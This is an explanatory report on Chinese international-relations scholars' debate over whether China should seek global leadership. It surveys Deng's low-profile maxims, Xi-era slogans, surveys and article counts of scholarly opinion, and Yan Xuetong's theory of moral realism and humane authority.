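# The debate among Chinese scholars over whether China should seek global leadership

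## What are Chinese scholars arguing about, and who are they?

China has the world's second-largest economy and a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, and its scholars of international relations disagree in public about how it should use that position. Some want China to lead the world, or to share leadership with other states. Others want it to concentrate on the Eurasian land mass to its west, or to limit its commitments abroad and attend to problems at home. The top leaders of the Chinese Communist Party (the Party), not the scholars, set foreign policy, and they express it in set phrases whose exact meaning they often leave open. Much of the scholars' argument is about what those phrases commit China to, and whether they still suit China now that it is more powerful.

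### Deng's low profile

The oldest phrase in the dispute is *taoguang yanghui*, traditionally credited to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader from the late 1970s. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (2025) translates it literally as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity". Many American writers prefer "hide your capabilities and bide your time", which suggests a hidden plan, while Chinese officials prefer the more modest "keep a low profile". The phrase belongs to a longer string of maxims, which some scholars count as twenty-four Chinese characters and others as twenty-eight. Another of these maxims is *juebu dangtou*, "never take the lead", which the Center for Strategic Translation's *Preparing China's National Security Strategy for the New Era* translates as "never claim leadership". A third, *yousuo zuowei*,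 means roughly "get some things done" and calls for action rather than restraint.

Deng gave his reasons on 24 December 1990, a year and a half after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests and while the Soviet Union was breaking up. In *Seize the Opportunity To Develop the Economy* (Deng 1990), he told leading members of the Party's Central Committee that some developing countries wanted China to lead the Third World, but that this was out of the question. He said China lacked the means and the strength for the role, and would gain nothing from it while losing most of its "initiative". But he added that China could not simply do nothing in international affairs, and should help create a new international political and economic order.

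Both sides of the later debate can find support in that paragraph. If Deng's real reasons were China's poverty and weakness, his advice was temporary, because he expected China to rank among the first countries in overall strength within another thirty to fifty years. His other reason, the loss of initiative, applies however rich China becomes, because any leader acquires followers who expect help and rivals who expect trouble. On that reading, the advice still holds. Deng did call the refusal to lead one of China's "basic state policies", which does not sound temporary, but he was speaking of the Third World, not the whole world.

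The question became pressing after the 2008 financial crisis, which China weathered better than most rich countries. According to the journal China Leadership Monitor, a growing number of commentators and members of the Party elite then held that a low-profile policy no longer suited China, by then the world's third-largest economy. Hu Jintao, who led the Party until 2012, tried to damp down the argument, but it continued after he left office. In The Diplomat's *China's Domestic Debate on Global Governance*, Chen Zheng of Shanghai Jiaotong University set out the two cases as they stood in 2016. Critics of the low profile said that a country rising so fast must act more boldly to protect its interests and widen its influence. Its supporters feared over-expansion and argued that a modest China would reassure other states, and so escape containment, and would be free to deal with its domestic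 problems.

### Xi and "striving for achievement"

Xi Jinping became Party leader in November 2012. On 24 and 25 October 2013 he held a conference on relations with neighbouring countries. The whole Politburo Standing Committee (the Party's innermost circle) and ambassadors to important countries attended. In *The Significance of Xi Jinping's "Chinese Dream" for Chinese Foreign Policy*, Sørensen (2015) reports that at the conference Xi urged China's diplomats to adopt *fenfa youwei*, "striving for achievement", be more active and take greater initiative.

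The official English text of the speech is milder. In *Diplomacy with Neighboring Countries*, Xi (2013) asks officials to "work harder" and to be "ever more active", but no phrase quite matches the slogan. The text gives only the main points, so the omission may mean little. The subject of the speech is more telling, because Xi was talking about China's neighbours. He still described peaceful development as the Party's strategic choice, and nothing in the published text amounts to a bid for global leadership.

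The larger conclusion came mostly from scholars. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, the best-known advocate of the new line, wrote within three months that China had spent more than twenty years with neither friends nor enemies and would now start to tell them apart. In *China's New Foreign Policy*, Yan (2014) expected states that sided with China to receive economic benefits and even security protection, and hostile states to face sanctions and isolation. He also wrote openly about China's options for achieving "global leadership". Three years later, in *China Must Not Overplay its Strategic Hand*, Yan (2017) dated the change from low profile to striving for achievement to 2012–2014. As its title suggests, he had some worries about China's strategy by then.

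How much policy changed is less certain than the slogans imply. Sørensen could not establish whether the leadership had formally adopted a new overall guideline, though she cites two researchers, Glaser and Pal, whose Chinese contacts told them that Deng's phrase had dropped out of internal meetings and Party documents. Angela Poh and Li Mingjiang judged that policy in Xi's first term was still in transition, held back by domestic preoccupations and inexperience. Avery Goldstein goes further in *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping* (2020), arguing that there was no fundamental break. He says China has pursued one aim since 1992, to regain its standing as an advanced country and great power, but has changed its approach twice. In 1996 it began reassuring others that its rise would be peaceful, and under Xi it also began pushing to reform the international order and resisting challenges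 more firmly. Goldstein's account seems safer, because the clear changes in tone and level of activity do not yet amount to a decision to lead the world.

### Leadership, hegemony and humane authority

Chinese writers cannot treat "leadership", "dominance" and "hegemony" as near-synonyms, as English-speaking commentators often do when describing what the United States has had since 1945. Hegemony, *baquan*, is dominance by one state over others, and in Chinese official language the term is always pejorative. Leadership depends on consent. Songruowen Ma, a doctoral student at Oxford writing in Asia Times, describes it as an exchange in which the leader offers material incentives, lasting commitments or an attractive vision, and the followers recognise it as leader in return. Humane authority, *wangdao*, is an old Confucian term that Yan has revived for the highest type of leadership, in which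 other states follow the leader because it is trustworthy and applies its principles consistently.

A Chinese scholar can therefore argue for leadership within limits, and for humane authority quite freely, but not for hegemony (*baquan*). One reason is that China accuses its rivals of hegemony. When Deng spoke in 1990 of the "hegemonist powers" contending for world domination, he meant the United States and the Soviet Union. The other reason is that Deng promised China would never seek hegemony, in a talk printed in his *Selected Works* as *We are working to revitalize the Chinese nation*, and his successors have repeated the promise. A professor who called for hegemony would be contradicting the Party while working at a university it controls.

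Yan's 2014 article shows how the constraint works. He was answering the American theorist John Mearsheimer, who uses "regional hegemony" as a neutral term for what every great power wants and China will therefore seek. Yan accepted Mearsheimer's theoretical assumptions but rejected his forecast of war. He wrote of China's "global leadership", and even of ways to reach "regional dominance" without conquest, but called neither of them hegemony. Chinese authors with very different ambitions all have to reject hegemony, so the rejection is weak evidence of what any of them wants. The alternatives they propose are more useful evidence.

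### The official line

Officials are more reluctant than scholars to use the word "leadership". In January 2017, days after Xi had defended globalisation at Davos, a foreign ministry official named Zhang Jun told foreign reporters that China was ready to lead the world economy if others stepped back (Lui, 2017, *China Says It Will Lead the World Economy*). But when Foreign Minister Wang Yi was asked on 8 March whether China was trying to displace the United States, he said that "we don't believe some countries should lead others" and that the proper subject was responsibility (Xinhua, 2017, *China to shoulder more responsibility rather than seeking leadership*). On 20 March he told a business audience that China "never has the intention to lead the world", which he thought needed partners rather than a lone hero (Wang, 2017, *Work Together to Build Partnerships and Pursue Peace and Development*).

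That September he wrote for a domestic readership in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's training school for officials. In *Forge Ahead under the Guidance of General Secretary Xi Jinping's Thought*, Wang (2017) credited China with having "played a leading role" in Asia-Pacific cooperation, in the G20 and in economic globalisation. Translation may account for some of the contrast, since Ma notes that officials like the softer verb *yinling*, "guiding", which can be translated as "leading". But even if Wang meant "guiding", he was claiming for China at home much of what he had disclaimed to foreigners.

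The pattern has changed only slightly since. Xinhua's *China has no intention to play 'game of thrones' on world stage* (2019) reported from New York that Wang said seeking hegemony had "never been in Chinese DNA". After his press conference in March 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, a commentary from the London institute Chatham House, *The Chinese foreign minister's press conference showed Beijing is still reticent* (2025), found Beijing eager to look like a source of stability but vague about what it would do. According to Ma, Wang spoke with satisfaction in December 2025 about China's growing capacity to lead new endeavours. Ma also describes a recent official report that redefines global leadership as something states and institutions exercise together as equals. That would let China use the word without accepting the burdens that have come with American leadership.

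The latest full statement is *Wang Yi* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and dated 8 March 2026. In it, the foreign minister promised that China would never seek hegemony or expansion however strong it became, and pointed to the commitment to peaceful development in China's Constitution. He also rejected the idea that major countries can run the world, which rules out, at least in words, joint management by China and the United States (often called a G2). He said major countries should instead be more generous and set an example of keeping the rules. His answer does not repeat the flat denial of 2017 that China has any intention to lead. This is weak evidence of a change, because he was asked a different question, but setting an example for other countries is close to leading them.

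### Who takes part

The most prominent voices work at universities. Yan is at Tsinghua, and Wang Jisi, his usual counterpart, is at Peking University. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) has called Yan an "assertive realist" who wants China to form alliances, and Wang Jisi a realist with liberal tendencies. HCSS names Wang Jisi among the thinkers who developed the low-profile strategy. In 2012 he proposed that China should "march west", giving more weight to Central Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. Shi Yinhong of Renmin University warns of strategic overstretch, in which the burdens of a state's commitments abroad outweigh the benefits. Qin Yaqing, long at China Foreign Affairs University, holds that a state's behaviour abroad stems from its identity.

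State think tanks are closer to the government. The China Institute of International Studies belongs to the foreign ministry, according to The Diplomat's *China* (2017). The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) belongs to the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence service. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is a very large state research body, where the philosopher Zhao Tingyang works on *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an ancient idea of world order.

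A writer can be close to a ministry without speaking for it. In *Chinese Views and Commentary on Periphery Diplomacy* (2014), Swaine sorts Chinese sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. He puts Yuan Peng, then a vice president of CICIR, in the last group, while describing him as well placed. Yuan included Africa, Europe and America in the outer ring of China's "great periphery", whereas the senior officials Swaine quotes used "periphery" to mean the small and medium-sized states nearby.

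Military writers tend to take a harder tone. Swaine found that the firmest language on maritime claims came most often from official military sources and commentators of lower standing. The boldest book on leadership, Colonel Liu Mingfu's bestseller *China Dream* (2009), argued, in Sørensen's summary, that China is entitled to lead the world because it is a superior nation tested by history. Xi took up the phrase "Chinese dream" three years later, but Sørensen points out that outsiders cannot know whether he got it from Liu or agrees with him.

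The last venue is newspaper commentary, which is the hardest to classify. Some of it is close to official. Swaine, for example, considers "Zhong Sheng", a pen name used for foreign-affairs commentary in the Party's *People's Daily*, quasi-authoritative. Other pieces are by the same professors in a more popular style, as when Yan writes for the nationalist tabloid *Global Times*.

Chinese scholars have mostly debated global leadership as a role that China might slowly grow into. An AI lead, meaning that one country's AI is far enough ahead of all others to give it a large economic, military or political advantage, could let China take on that role sooner. If China had such a lead, Deng's argument that the country was too weak for global leadership would no longer apply, and the Party would have to decide whether his other reason for declining it still did.

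## How wide is the range of views, and how has it been measured?

### Seven schools in 2011

In *Coping with a Conflicted China* (2011), the American political scientist David Shambaugh divided the debate into seven schools of thought along a spectrum from isolation to full participation in global institutions.

| School | What its members believe | What they want China to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nativists | The outside world is hostile, and the international system favours rich imperialist countries | Stay out of international affairs and close the door to Western influence |
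| Realists | States live in an unpredictable world where strength counts most | Build up national power and serve narrowly defined national interests |
| Major Powers | China needs the technology, capital, energy and security that good relations with strong states bring | Put the United States first (a few say Russia) and worry less about poorer countries |
| Asia First | An unstable neighbourhood would hold back China's development | Concentrate on its neighbours and on regional cooperation |
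| Global South | China is still a developing country and belongs with the others | Side with developing countries and shift power and resources from North to South |
| Selective Multilateralists | Foreign commitments are risky, but China must not look like a free rider | Take on international tasks gradually, where its own security is at stake |
| Globalists | Some problems cross borders, and sovereignty has limits | Accept global responsibilities in proportion to its power, largely through the United Nations |

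Shambaugh judged that the Realists were dominant, that the Nativists influenced them strongly, and that the Major Powers and Global South schools had less influence. The Realists disagreed about how China should use its strength. Those he calls offensive wanted to exert it, for instance by exploiting China's holdings of US Treasury bonds to make Washington stop selling arms to Taiwan. Defensive Realists preferred to keep a strong military in reserve as a deterrent.

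Shambaugh saw the Globalists fading from both the Foreign Ministry and the universities by the end of 2009, as suspicion grew of "global governance", the management of shared problems through international institutions. Many scholars thought it was a Western trap to use up China's resources. A Party official told him that the United States had tried to subvert China in the 1980s and contain it in the 1990s, and was now trying to "overextend" it.

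This line measures how involved scholars think China should be abroad, not whether they think it should lead, so a scholar who wants China to lead the world has no obvious place on it. Yan Xuetong appears on it twice. He is a staunch Realist, but he is also grouped with the Globalists because he wanted China to use its power in international institutions. Wang Jisi is in the Major Powers school, most of whose members put relations with Washington first, yet a year later he proposed that China "march west". Shambaugh allowed for such cases, preferring to speak of "tendencies" and warning that individual scholars mix them. He relied on his own reading, interviews and conferences, without a sample or a count, so "dominant" is only an experienced observer's impression.

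Xu Jin, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, divided up the argument differently. According to The Diplomat's *Chinese Foreign Policy Needs Major Reform*, he listed six "myths" in 2014 that he wanted Chinese foreign policy to discard:

- China should keep a low profile.
- China should not form alliances.
- China should not seek leadership.
- China will not become a superpower.
- The relationship with the United States is the most important one.
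- Foreign policy should serve economic development.

Xu listed these beliefs to argue against them, not to measure how common they were, but his list is still some evidence that people held them, since there is little point in attacking a belief that nobody holds. The list also separates questions that Shambaugh's single line combines. Someone can oppose alliances and still want China to lead, or expect China to become a superpower and still think it should keep quiet about it. Xu predicted that new ideas would gradually replace all six beliefs within ten years.

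### Counting articles

In *Securing China's core interests*, Zeng, Xiao and Breslin (2015) counted the views expressed in 108 articles from a database of Chinese academic journals. The articles were published between 2008 and 2013 and had "core interests" in the title or keywords. Core interests are those on which China's leaders say they will never compromise, such as the claim to Taiwan. Two people read and coded every article, and their codings agreed more than 92 per cent of the time.

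About a fifth of the articles described China's core interests as challenged or damaged and concluded that China should abandon the low profile. This is a sizeable minority, given that the leadership had not renounced that policy. The other four-fifths did not necessarily defend it, since an article about energy supplies, for example, might not mention it. Over half of all the articles described the United States as damaging China's national interests, although 11 per cent said that it had helped or might help to protect them.

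The count is hard to reconcile with Shambaugh's account of Realist dominance. Authors mentioned realism more than any other theory, but it came up in fewer than 14 per cent of the articles, and almost four-fifths mentioned no mainstream theory of international relations. A writer can reason like a realist without citing realism, so the safer conclusion is that most of these authors were arguing about policy, and that sorting them into theoretical schools classifies them more neatly than they classified themselves.

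Zeng and Breslin (2016), two of the same researchers, looked for change over time in *China's new type of great power relations*. They read 141 Chinese articles with that phrase, a slogan of Xi's, in their titles. Chinese analysts and policymakers had rejected the idea of a G2 with the United States in 2009, but Zeng and Breslin found that the mainstream had since moved to what they call a "G2 with Chinese characteristics". Most authors now saw China as a great power, but one that was still rising, which limited the international responsibilities they thought it had. The sample probably exaggerates the shift, because people who put a leader's slogan in their titles are unlikely to be his strongest critics.

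Jinghan Zeng's short working paper *Towards a New Sino-centric World Order* (2019) covers the dispute over grand strategy, a state's overall plan for using its power. Zeng describes much the same two camps as Chen Zheng did in 2016. In Zeng's account, critics of the low profile argue that China's economy is too large to hide and that the country should become a "responsible global leader". Zeng thinks that Xi clearly chose leadership from 2012, and points to the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the Belt and Road Initiative (a programme of infrastructure and investment abroad) and a larger role in UN peacekeeping. Goldstein saw no fundamental break over much the same years.

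More surprisingly, Zeng observes that the argument had reversed again by 2019. Many Chinese strategists blamed the trade war with the United States on China seeking leadership too early, and they wanted to return to keeping a low profile. This was part of a wider debate about overstretch, which Pu and Wang have surveyed.

In *China Debates Its Global Role*, edited by Breslin and Ren (2022), Chinese specialists review their colleagues' work on subjects including world order, regional order, multilateralism, foreign aid and international law. Breslin and Ren conclude that there is no single conception of what China thinks and wants. The chapter closest to the leadership question is *Striving for achievement in a new era*, by Wei Ling (2020). It follows the official wording as it changed after 2008, from "attaining some achievement" to "proactively attaining achievement" around 2011 and "striving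 for achievement" in 2013, and identifies roughly three rounds of scholarly debate. Wei found general agreement that China's diplomacy should be more active, but scholars disagreed about what it should achieve (strategic strength, power within institutions, or influence over international norms) and how. This is a well-informed reading by an insider, but because it organises the debate around the Party's phrases, it is likely to find scholars following them.

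### What Chinese scholars expect to happen

The most recent of these studies covers what Chinese scholars think will happen, rather than what they want. For *China rises in an unstable world*, von Sydow (2026), an analyst at the Swedish National China Centre, searched Chinese academic databases by keyword and collected about 60 texts published since early 2022. Most are journal articles and think-tank reports, with a few pieces of scholarly analysis from the news media. Von Sydow defined a forecast as a flat statement about the future, such as "X will happen" or "X is not likely to happen", and left out most statements of the form "if X, then Y". Von Sydow also excluded texts that followed the official line too closely or seemed timed for a summit or state visit, and gave extra attention to forecasts of things the Party would not welcome, since these were less likely to be flattery.

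The authors expect China to gain influence and move towards the centre of world affairs, and the "Global South", which in Chinese usage always includes China, to rise with it. Almost all also expect a long period of instability, for which they often blame the United States. But many think the West will remain predominant for a long time, and according to von Sydow, even the forecasts that reach to mid-century do not describe a completed transfer of power to China.

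Forecasts by two professors differ widely. Tang Shiping of Fudan University, writing in 2023 about the decade to 2032, expected no drastic change in the distribution of power. He thought the long-term balance would depend mainly on whether the United States and its partners could form a united front against China. Xia Qingjie, an economist at Peking University, predicted in 2025 that by 2040 China would have the world's largest economy and most advanced technology, match the United States militarily, and stand at the centre of an international system that it led. Xia's forecast comes close to the completed transfer that von Sydow finds missing. The different dates explain only part of the gap, because Xia also expects American pressure to last until about 2040 and fail.

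Nearly all the scholars expect the rivalry with the United States to continue. One author's "preliminary estimate" is that it will last 15 to 25 years, and another article predicts a G2 by mid-century. They agree less about how long American hegemony will last. Some think Trump is speeding up its decline by alienating allies, but they see the competition as structural and expect it to outlast him. Von Sydow also reports that scholars consider a war over Taiwan unlikely in the next few years, but cites only one article for this, by Wang Jisi, one of the field's more moderate scholars.

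The scholars in von Sydow's sample expect relations with Russia to stay good because the two countries share interests in border security, regional stability and energy. But most expect Russia itself to lose influence in Central Asia and elsewhere. One 2024 analysis argues that Russia's turn towards China will last only six to ten years, because Moscow wants autonomy and will eventually mend its relations with the West. Von Sydow excluded much of the writing on Russia as propaganda, so these doubts are probably more common in the sample than in the literature as a whole.

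The forecasters judge Europe most harshly. They see a divided group of countries that struggle to define their interests, let alone defend them, although official rhetoric describes Europe as a pole in a multipolar world. Most expect Europe's ties with the United States to hold in the medium term and weaken in the long term. They disagree about whether Trump is trying to control Europe or to be rid of it.

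The scholars attribute nearly all of this to technology and economic growth. They credit China's strength to its industry and innovation, and attribute the weakness of Russia and Europe largely to their failure to keep up. They foresee two technological superpowers with everyone else far behind, and a "smart divide" between countries that adopt new technology quickly and those that do not. They rarely mention population, and then usually as a Western problem, although China's own population is ageing and shrinking. They do not discuss climate in any of the texts.

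This evidence has to be used with care in an argument about leadership. Xia's prediction that China will lead an international system is not advice to seek that position, and an advocate of restraint could accept the prediction and argue that China should therefore avoid spoiling its chances. Leaving out conditional statements makes the problem worse, because forecasters give advice in sentences such as "if China overreaches, other states will combine against it". Von Sydow's summaries also use words like "many" and "most" without giving counts. Moving from these summaries to what "China believes" is a large step, which the report calls tentative.

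### Published opinion and other opinion

Articles are not a random sample of scholars' views, because editors choose them, censors rule out some arguments, and authors who publish often are counted more than once. Niu Xinchun, a researcher at CICIR, wrote two of the 108 articles on core interests. Leaders also affect what people write about. A third of the articles in that set published in 2013, Xi's first full year in charge, cited his remarks on core interests.

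*How China sees the world*, by Feng, He and Li, compares surveys of scholars at an annual conference in Beijing from 2014 to 2017 with articles in China's top five international relations journals. A majority of those surveyed thought that China should adjust its low-profile policy and form military alliances. The articles were more varied and more careful, and called for revising the principles of keeping a low profile and avoiding alliances rather than abandoning them. Conference attendees are not a random sample, but the gap suggests that studies of published work, which make up most of those described here, understate scholars' support for a bolder policy.

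A reader also cannot infer which policy scholars favour from how strong they think China is. In a 2013 survey of Chinese scholars in Beijing, Feng (2014) found that those more pessimistic about Chinese power were more likely to prefer an assertive foreign policy. If that still holds, the scholars who make confident forecasts in von Sydow's texts may favour a patient foreign policy.

Counting schools does not measure their influence, either. Shambaugh himself thought that the Nativists made "a lot of thunder but little rain", and Zeng and colleagues warned that some opinions matter more politically than others and that foreigners can easily pick the ones that confirm what they already believe. A school's influence can also change with a leader's priorities, even if its arguments get no better or worse. The Major Powers school dominated in the 1990s, when President Jiang Zemin put relations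 with America first, and lost ground under Hu Jintao, who did not.

In a poll conducted between April and June 2025, nine in ten Chinese respondents wanted their country to play an active role in world affairs, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*. But they were divided over whether it should share leadership or seek dominance, according to the Council's *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*.

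### What moved between 2011 and 2026

Shambaugh recorded what people wanted and von Sydow recorded what they expected, so the two can be compared only roughly. Some changes are large enough to be clear anyway. In 2010 China's association of international relations scholars met in Lanzhou and, after a heated debate, concluded that keeping a low profile was still a good guide. They advised against confronting the United States or heading an "anti-Western camp". Ten years later Wei found general agreement on a more active diplomacy.

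Views of American power have also changed. When Feng and He surveyed China's America specialists in 2012, almost half thought that the United States would remain the global hegemon for another ten years. In von Sydow's texts, the writers usually assume that America is declining and argue about how fast. Scholars have become somewhat less wary of international institutions too. Those who saw global governance as a trap in 2010 had in mind institutions that Western countries had designed. In the recent forecasts, scholars have high hopes for the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, in all of which China has a large say. Opinion of Europe, by contrast, was already low in 2011 and remains low.

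Xu's ten-year period ended in 2024, with mixed results. The belief that China will not become a superpower has largely disappeared. The belief that China's relationship with the United States matters most is as strong as ever, although the two countries are now mostly rivals. Support for keeping a low profile fell, then partly recovered during the trade war. As for the myth that China should not seek leadership, Xia can now predict in print that China will lead an international system, but the forecasters still tend to describe China's rise as defensive and to deny that China wants to replace the United States.

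## What does Yan Xuetong mean by humane leadership?

Yan Xuetong has gone further than most Chinese advocates of global leadership because he has a general theory of how states win and lose it. According to this theory, moral realism, the quality of political leadership decides which great powers rise and fall. He usually calls humane leadership "humane authority", and he hopes China will provide it one day.

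Yan trained at Berkeley under the American theorist Kenneth Waltz and worked for almost twenty years at CICIR before joining Tsinghua in 2000, according to the Center for the Study of Contemporary China's *China's Rise and IR Theory*. Waltz explained world politics mainly by how power is distributed among states, but Yan also takes into account morality and the character of individual leaders, both of which Waltz left out.

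### Why a weaker state can overtake a stronger one

In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers*, Yan (2019) asks how a state with much less material strength than the leading power can replace it. He is thinking of China, which narrowed the gap with the United States early in this century although it was behind in wealth, technology, education and military strength. Older theories mostly explain why leading powers decline. Paul Kennedy blamed taking on more commitments than a state could defend, Robert Gilpin the expense of maintaining an international order, and Richard Ned Lebow hubris. Yan objects that none of these theories explains why one challenger gets ahead while others facing the same weakened leader do not.

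Yan Xuetong argues that a rising state succeeds because it has better leaders than its rivals. In a May 2016 speech, which he later revised for print, Yan (2017) defined political leadership as the direction, capability and determination that a government shows in reforming and adapting its policies. He is referring to the whole leading group, although he often uses the top leader to represent it. If he is right, the quality of leadership explains both why the dominant state declines and why one rising state succeeds while the others fail.

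Material strength still matters, because it sets a state's goals. A small state wants to survive, a regional power wants to dominate its region, and a rising state wants more influence in the world. Leadership determines how the state pursues those goals. In 2013, for example, China's capabilities were much the same as the year before, but its strategy changed from keeping a low profile to striving for achievement. Yan thinks the strategy changed because the new leader believed in power, whereas his predecessors from Deng onwards had cared more about wealth.

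In *Yan Xuetong says policy makers should be placed at the center*, Yan (2025) compares the leader to an actor and the domestic and international environment to a theatre. Lighting, props and orchestra all affect a performance, but the actor's quality matters most. His main example is Donald Trump, who turned away from allies that American presidents had relied on since 1945. The distribution of power had not changed between Joe Biden's presidency and Trump's second term, so it cannot explain the change in policy. This is a fair point against any theory that relies on structure alone. Yan's Indian example is weaker. He says Narendra Modi's government moved from confronting China to cooperating with it, without any structural cause, after Trump put a 50 per cent tariff on India. But the tariff was a large change in India's environment, and a theorist like Waltz would not be surprised by Modi's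 reaction.

*Ideal Morality and Realist Interest of Moral Realism* (2024), a review chapter in a book of essays on the theory, edited by Yan and his colleague Fang Yuanyuan, praises the theory for explaining so much with one variable. It also calls the theory provocative, because most theorists limit what they try to explain. Waltz, for example, said that his own theory could not explain why a state made a certain move last Tuesday. Yan wants his to cover individual leaders, states and the whole international system.

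If leaders matter this much, it is important to know where good ones come from. The British theorist Barry Buzan (2026) argues in *We will need to be lucky* that countries choose their leaders in such diverse ways that the result is close to random, and that few of these ways are designed to produce people who are both capable and virtuous. If so, Yan may be right about what makes great powers rise but still be unable to predict which ones will.

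### The capability formula

Yan expresses the role of leadership in a formula for a state's comprehensive capability, CC:

CC = (M + E + C) × P

M is military capability, E is economic capability, C is cultural capability, and P is political capability, which depends mainly on how well the leadership works. The first three are resources, and P multiplies them because Yan thinks they have an effect abroad only when a government uses them.

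An example with invented numbers shows how this answers his puzzle. Suppose the dominant state has resources of 100 and a leadership multiplier of 0.8, for a capability of 80, while a rising state has resources of 70 and a multiplier of 1.2, for a capability of 84. The rising state overtakes whenever its advantage in leadership is proportionally larger than its rival's advantage in resources. Here the ratio of the multipliers is 1.5 and the ratio of the resources is about 1.43, so the lead is narrow. The dominant state would regain it by raising its multiplier to 0.9. If both states had a multiplier of 1.2, the dominant state would lead by 120 to 84. Yan likewise concludes that when the two have the same type of leadership, the one with more resources has the better chance.

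By adding the resources together in his equation, Yan assumes that a state can make up for a small army with a large economy. He then multiplies the total by P, which assumes that no amount of resources can make up for a complete failure of leadership. He cites the Soviet Union, which at the end of 1991 still had a stronger army, economy and culture than most countries. In his view, it collapsed because the efficiency of its leadership had fallen to zero.

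Leadership also affects resources over time, since a good government makes the economy and the army grow faster. A trustworthy government also attracts allies, who bring their own resources and are then unavailable to its rivals. The formula summarizes what Yan thinks matters, but he gives no units and no way of measuring P when he introduces it, so nobody could use it as it stands to rank China against the United States.

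### What Yan takes from Xunzi

Moral realism grew out of research that Yan began in 2005 on Chinese political thought from before 221 BCE, when the state of Qin conquered its rivals and founded the first Chinese empire. Before then, several Chinese states competed with no effective authority above them, as realists say modern states do.

Yan owes most to Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE. In *China's ancient statecraft and the future of the global order*, Kallio (2026) explains that Xunzi distinguished three kinds of ruler with power beyond their borders. A true king (*wang*) is righteous and just, and people submit to him willingly. An overlord (*ba*) keeps his word and observes the law, and so gains allies. The third kind of ruler relies on intrigue and force (*qiang*) to take land. Yan translates these as humane authority, hegemony and tyranny.

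Xunzi was more tolerant of overlords than Mencius, the other great Confucian of the age, who approved only of true kings. Xunzi thought that an alliance under one dominant ruler was better than anarchy, that such a ruler might become a true king if he had good Confucian advisers, and that even a true king would find military strength useful. Yan therefore follows an ancient precedent when he combines morality with armies and alliances. He takes the principle of leading by example from Confucius. *Guanzi*, a text named after a minister of the seventh century BCE, is his source for the idea that a small, well-governed state can matter more than a large, badly governed one.

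Chinese and foreign scholars often treat moral realism as a Chinese alternative to Western theory. Ren's *A Chinese Theory of International Relations, on China's Own Terms* (2025) includes it in a survey of such theories for *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Yan, however, intends it to apply to every great power. In *The Essence of Interstate Leadership* (2023), which he edited with Fang, he quotes Peter Katzenstein's remark that Yan considers building a "Chinese School" unnecessary and even harmful.

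### Four kinds of national leadership

Yan classifies national leaderships by whether they want to maintain or raise their country's international standing, and by whether they are responsible. By "responsible" he means that they admit mistakes and change course when a policy fails.

| Type | Aim | When policy fails | Likely strategy of a rising state | One of Yan's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
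| Inactive | Keep the country's standing | Carries on | Avoid conflict, if necessary by lowering its goals | The Chinese government's ban in 2004 on the word "rise" in official documents |
| Conservative | Keep the country's standing | Changes course | Use trade and economic cooperation to ease tensions | China's attempts in the mid-1990s to improve political relations through economic ones |
| Proactive | Raise the country's standing | Changes course | Win international support, above all through alliances | Emperor Taizong of the Tang dynasty (626–649) |
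| Aggressive | Raise the country's standing | Carries on | Expand by military force | Genghis Khan |

Yan thinks that proactive leadership is very rare, and that it gives a rising state its best chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. Taizong qualifies as a proactive leader partly because he admitted mistakes to his ministers and other subordinates forty-four times in eighteen years. Aggressive leadership can damage the leader's own country, as Mao Zedong's did during the Cultural Revolution.

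A country's type of leadership can change quickly. In Yan's view, the United States went from conservative to proactive when Bill Clinton succeeded George H. W. Bush, to aggressive under George W. Bush, and back to conservative under Barack Obama. The type can also change under a single ruler. Yan cites psychological research suggesting that long periods in power make leaders more impulsive and less aware of risk. His latest example, in a passage that does not mention Xi Jinping, is Vladimir Putin, whose leadership he considers proactive at first and aggressive by 2018.

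This classification favours critics of the low profile. Yan writes that most Chinese who want to avoid conflict with the United States follow the Daoist philosophy of non-interference, which makes them supporters of inactive leadership, and he defines inactive leadership as irresponsible. A defender of the low profile would answer that avoiding war with a stronger country is about the most responsible thing a government can do. Yan's two questions don't rule that out, because a government can avoid conflict and still admit its mistakes.

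### Four kinds of international leadership

A government can give orders at home, but abroad it has to persuade or coerce other states. Yan therefore classifies international leadership by two different tests. One is trustworthiness, or "strategic credibility", which depends on whether a state keeps its promises, especially to its allies. The other is consistency, which depends on whether it acts on the same principles towards everyone or applies a double standard.

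| Type | Trustworthy? | Consistent? | How it leads | Yan's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane authority | Yes | Yes | Obeys international norms, rewards states that obey them and punishes states that break them | The Western Zhou dynasty; Franklin Roosevelt's administration |
| Hegemony | Yes | No | Keeps its promises to allies and is ruthless towards rivals | The state of Qi in the seventh century BCE; the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War |
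| Tyranny | No | Yes | Pursues power in every case and rules by fear | The Qin dynasty; Nazi Germany |
| Anemocracy | No | No | Bullies weak states and gives way to strong ones | King You of Zhou in the eighth century BCE |

Yan adds a fourth type, anemocracy (a rare word formed from the Greek for wind), to Xunzi's three. King You, for example, supposedly amused a favourite concubine by lighting the beacons that summoned his allies' troops, so nobody answered when invaders did come. Yan notes that some American scholars place Trump's first administration in this category.

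Consistency alone is not a virtue, since a tyranny is also consistent. Trust matters more because it gives a state what Yan calls authority, which he distinguishes from power. A police officer has power over drivers, who have to obey, while a doctor has authority over patients, who follow advice because they trust the doctor's knowledge. Yan thinks the United States gained power but lost authority after it invaded Iraq in 2003 without United Nations authorisation.

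Yan's "hegemony" is milder than the *baquan* that Chinese officials condemn. It is his second-best type of leadership, and it can keep allies united and maintain a fairly stable order. He classifies both Cold War superpowers as hegemonies, but the Soviet Union fits badly because a hegemony is supposed to be trustworthy to its allies. Later in the same book, he writes that Moscow used invasions to change its allies' governments and lost their loyalty as a result. Yan could reply that his categories are ideal types and that most real leaderships mix two of them.

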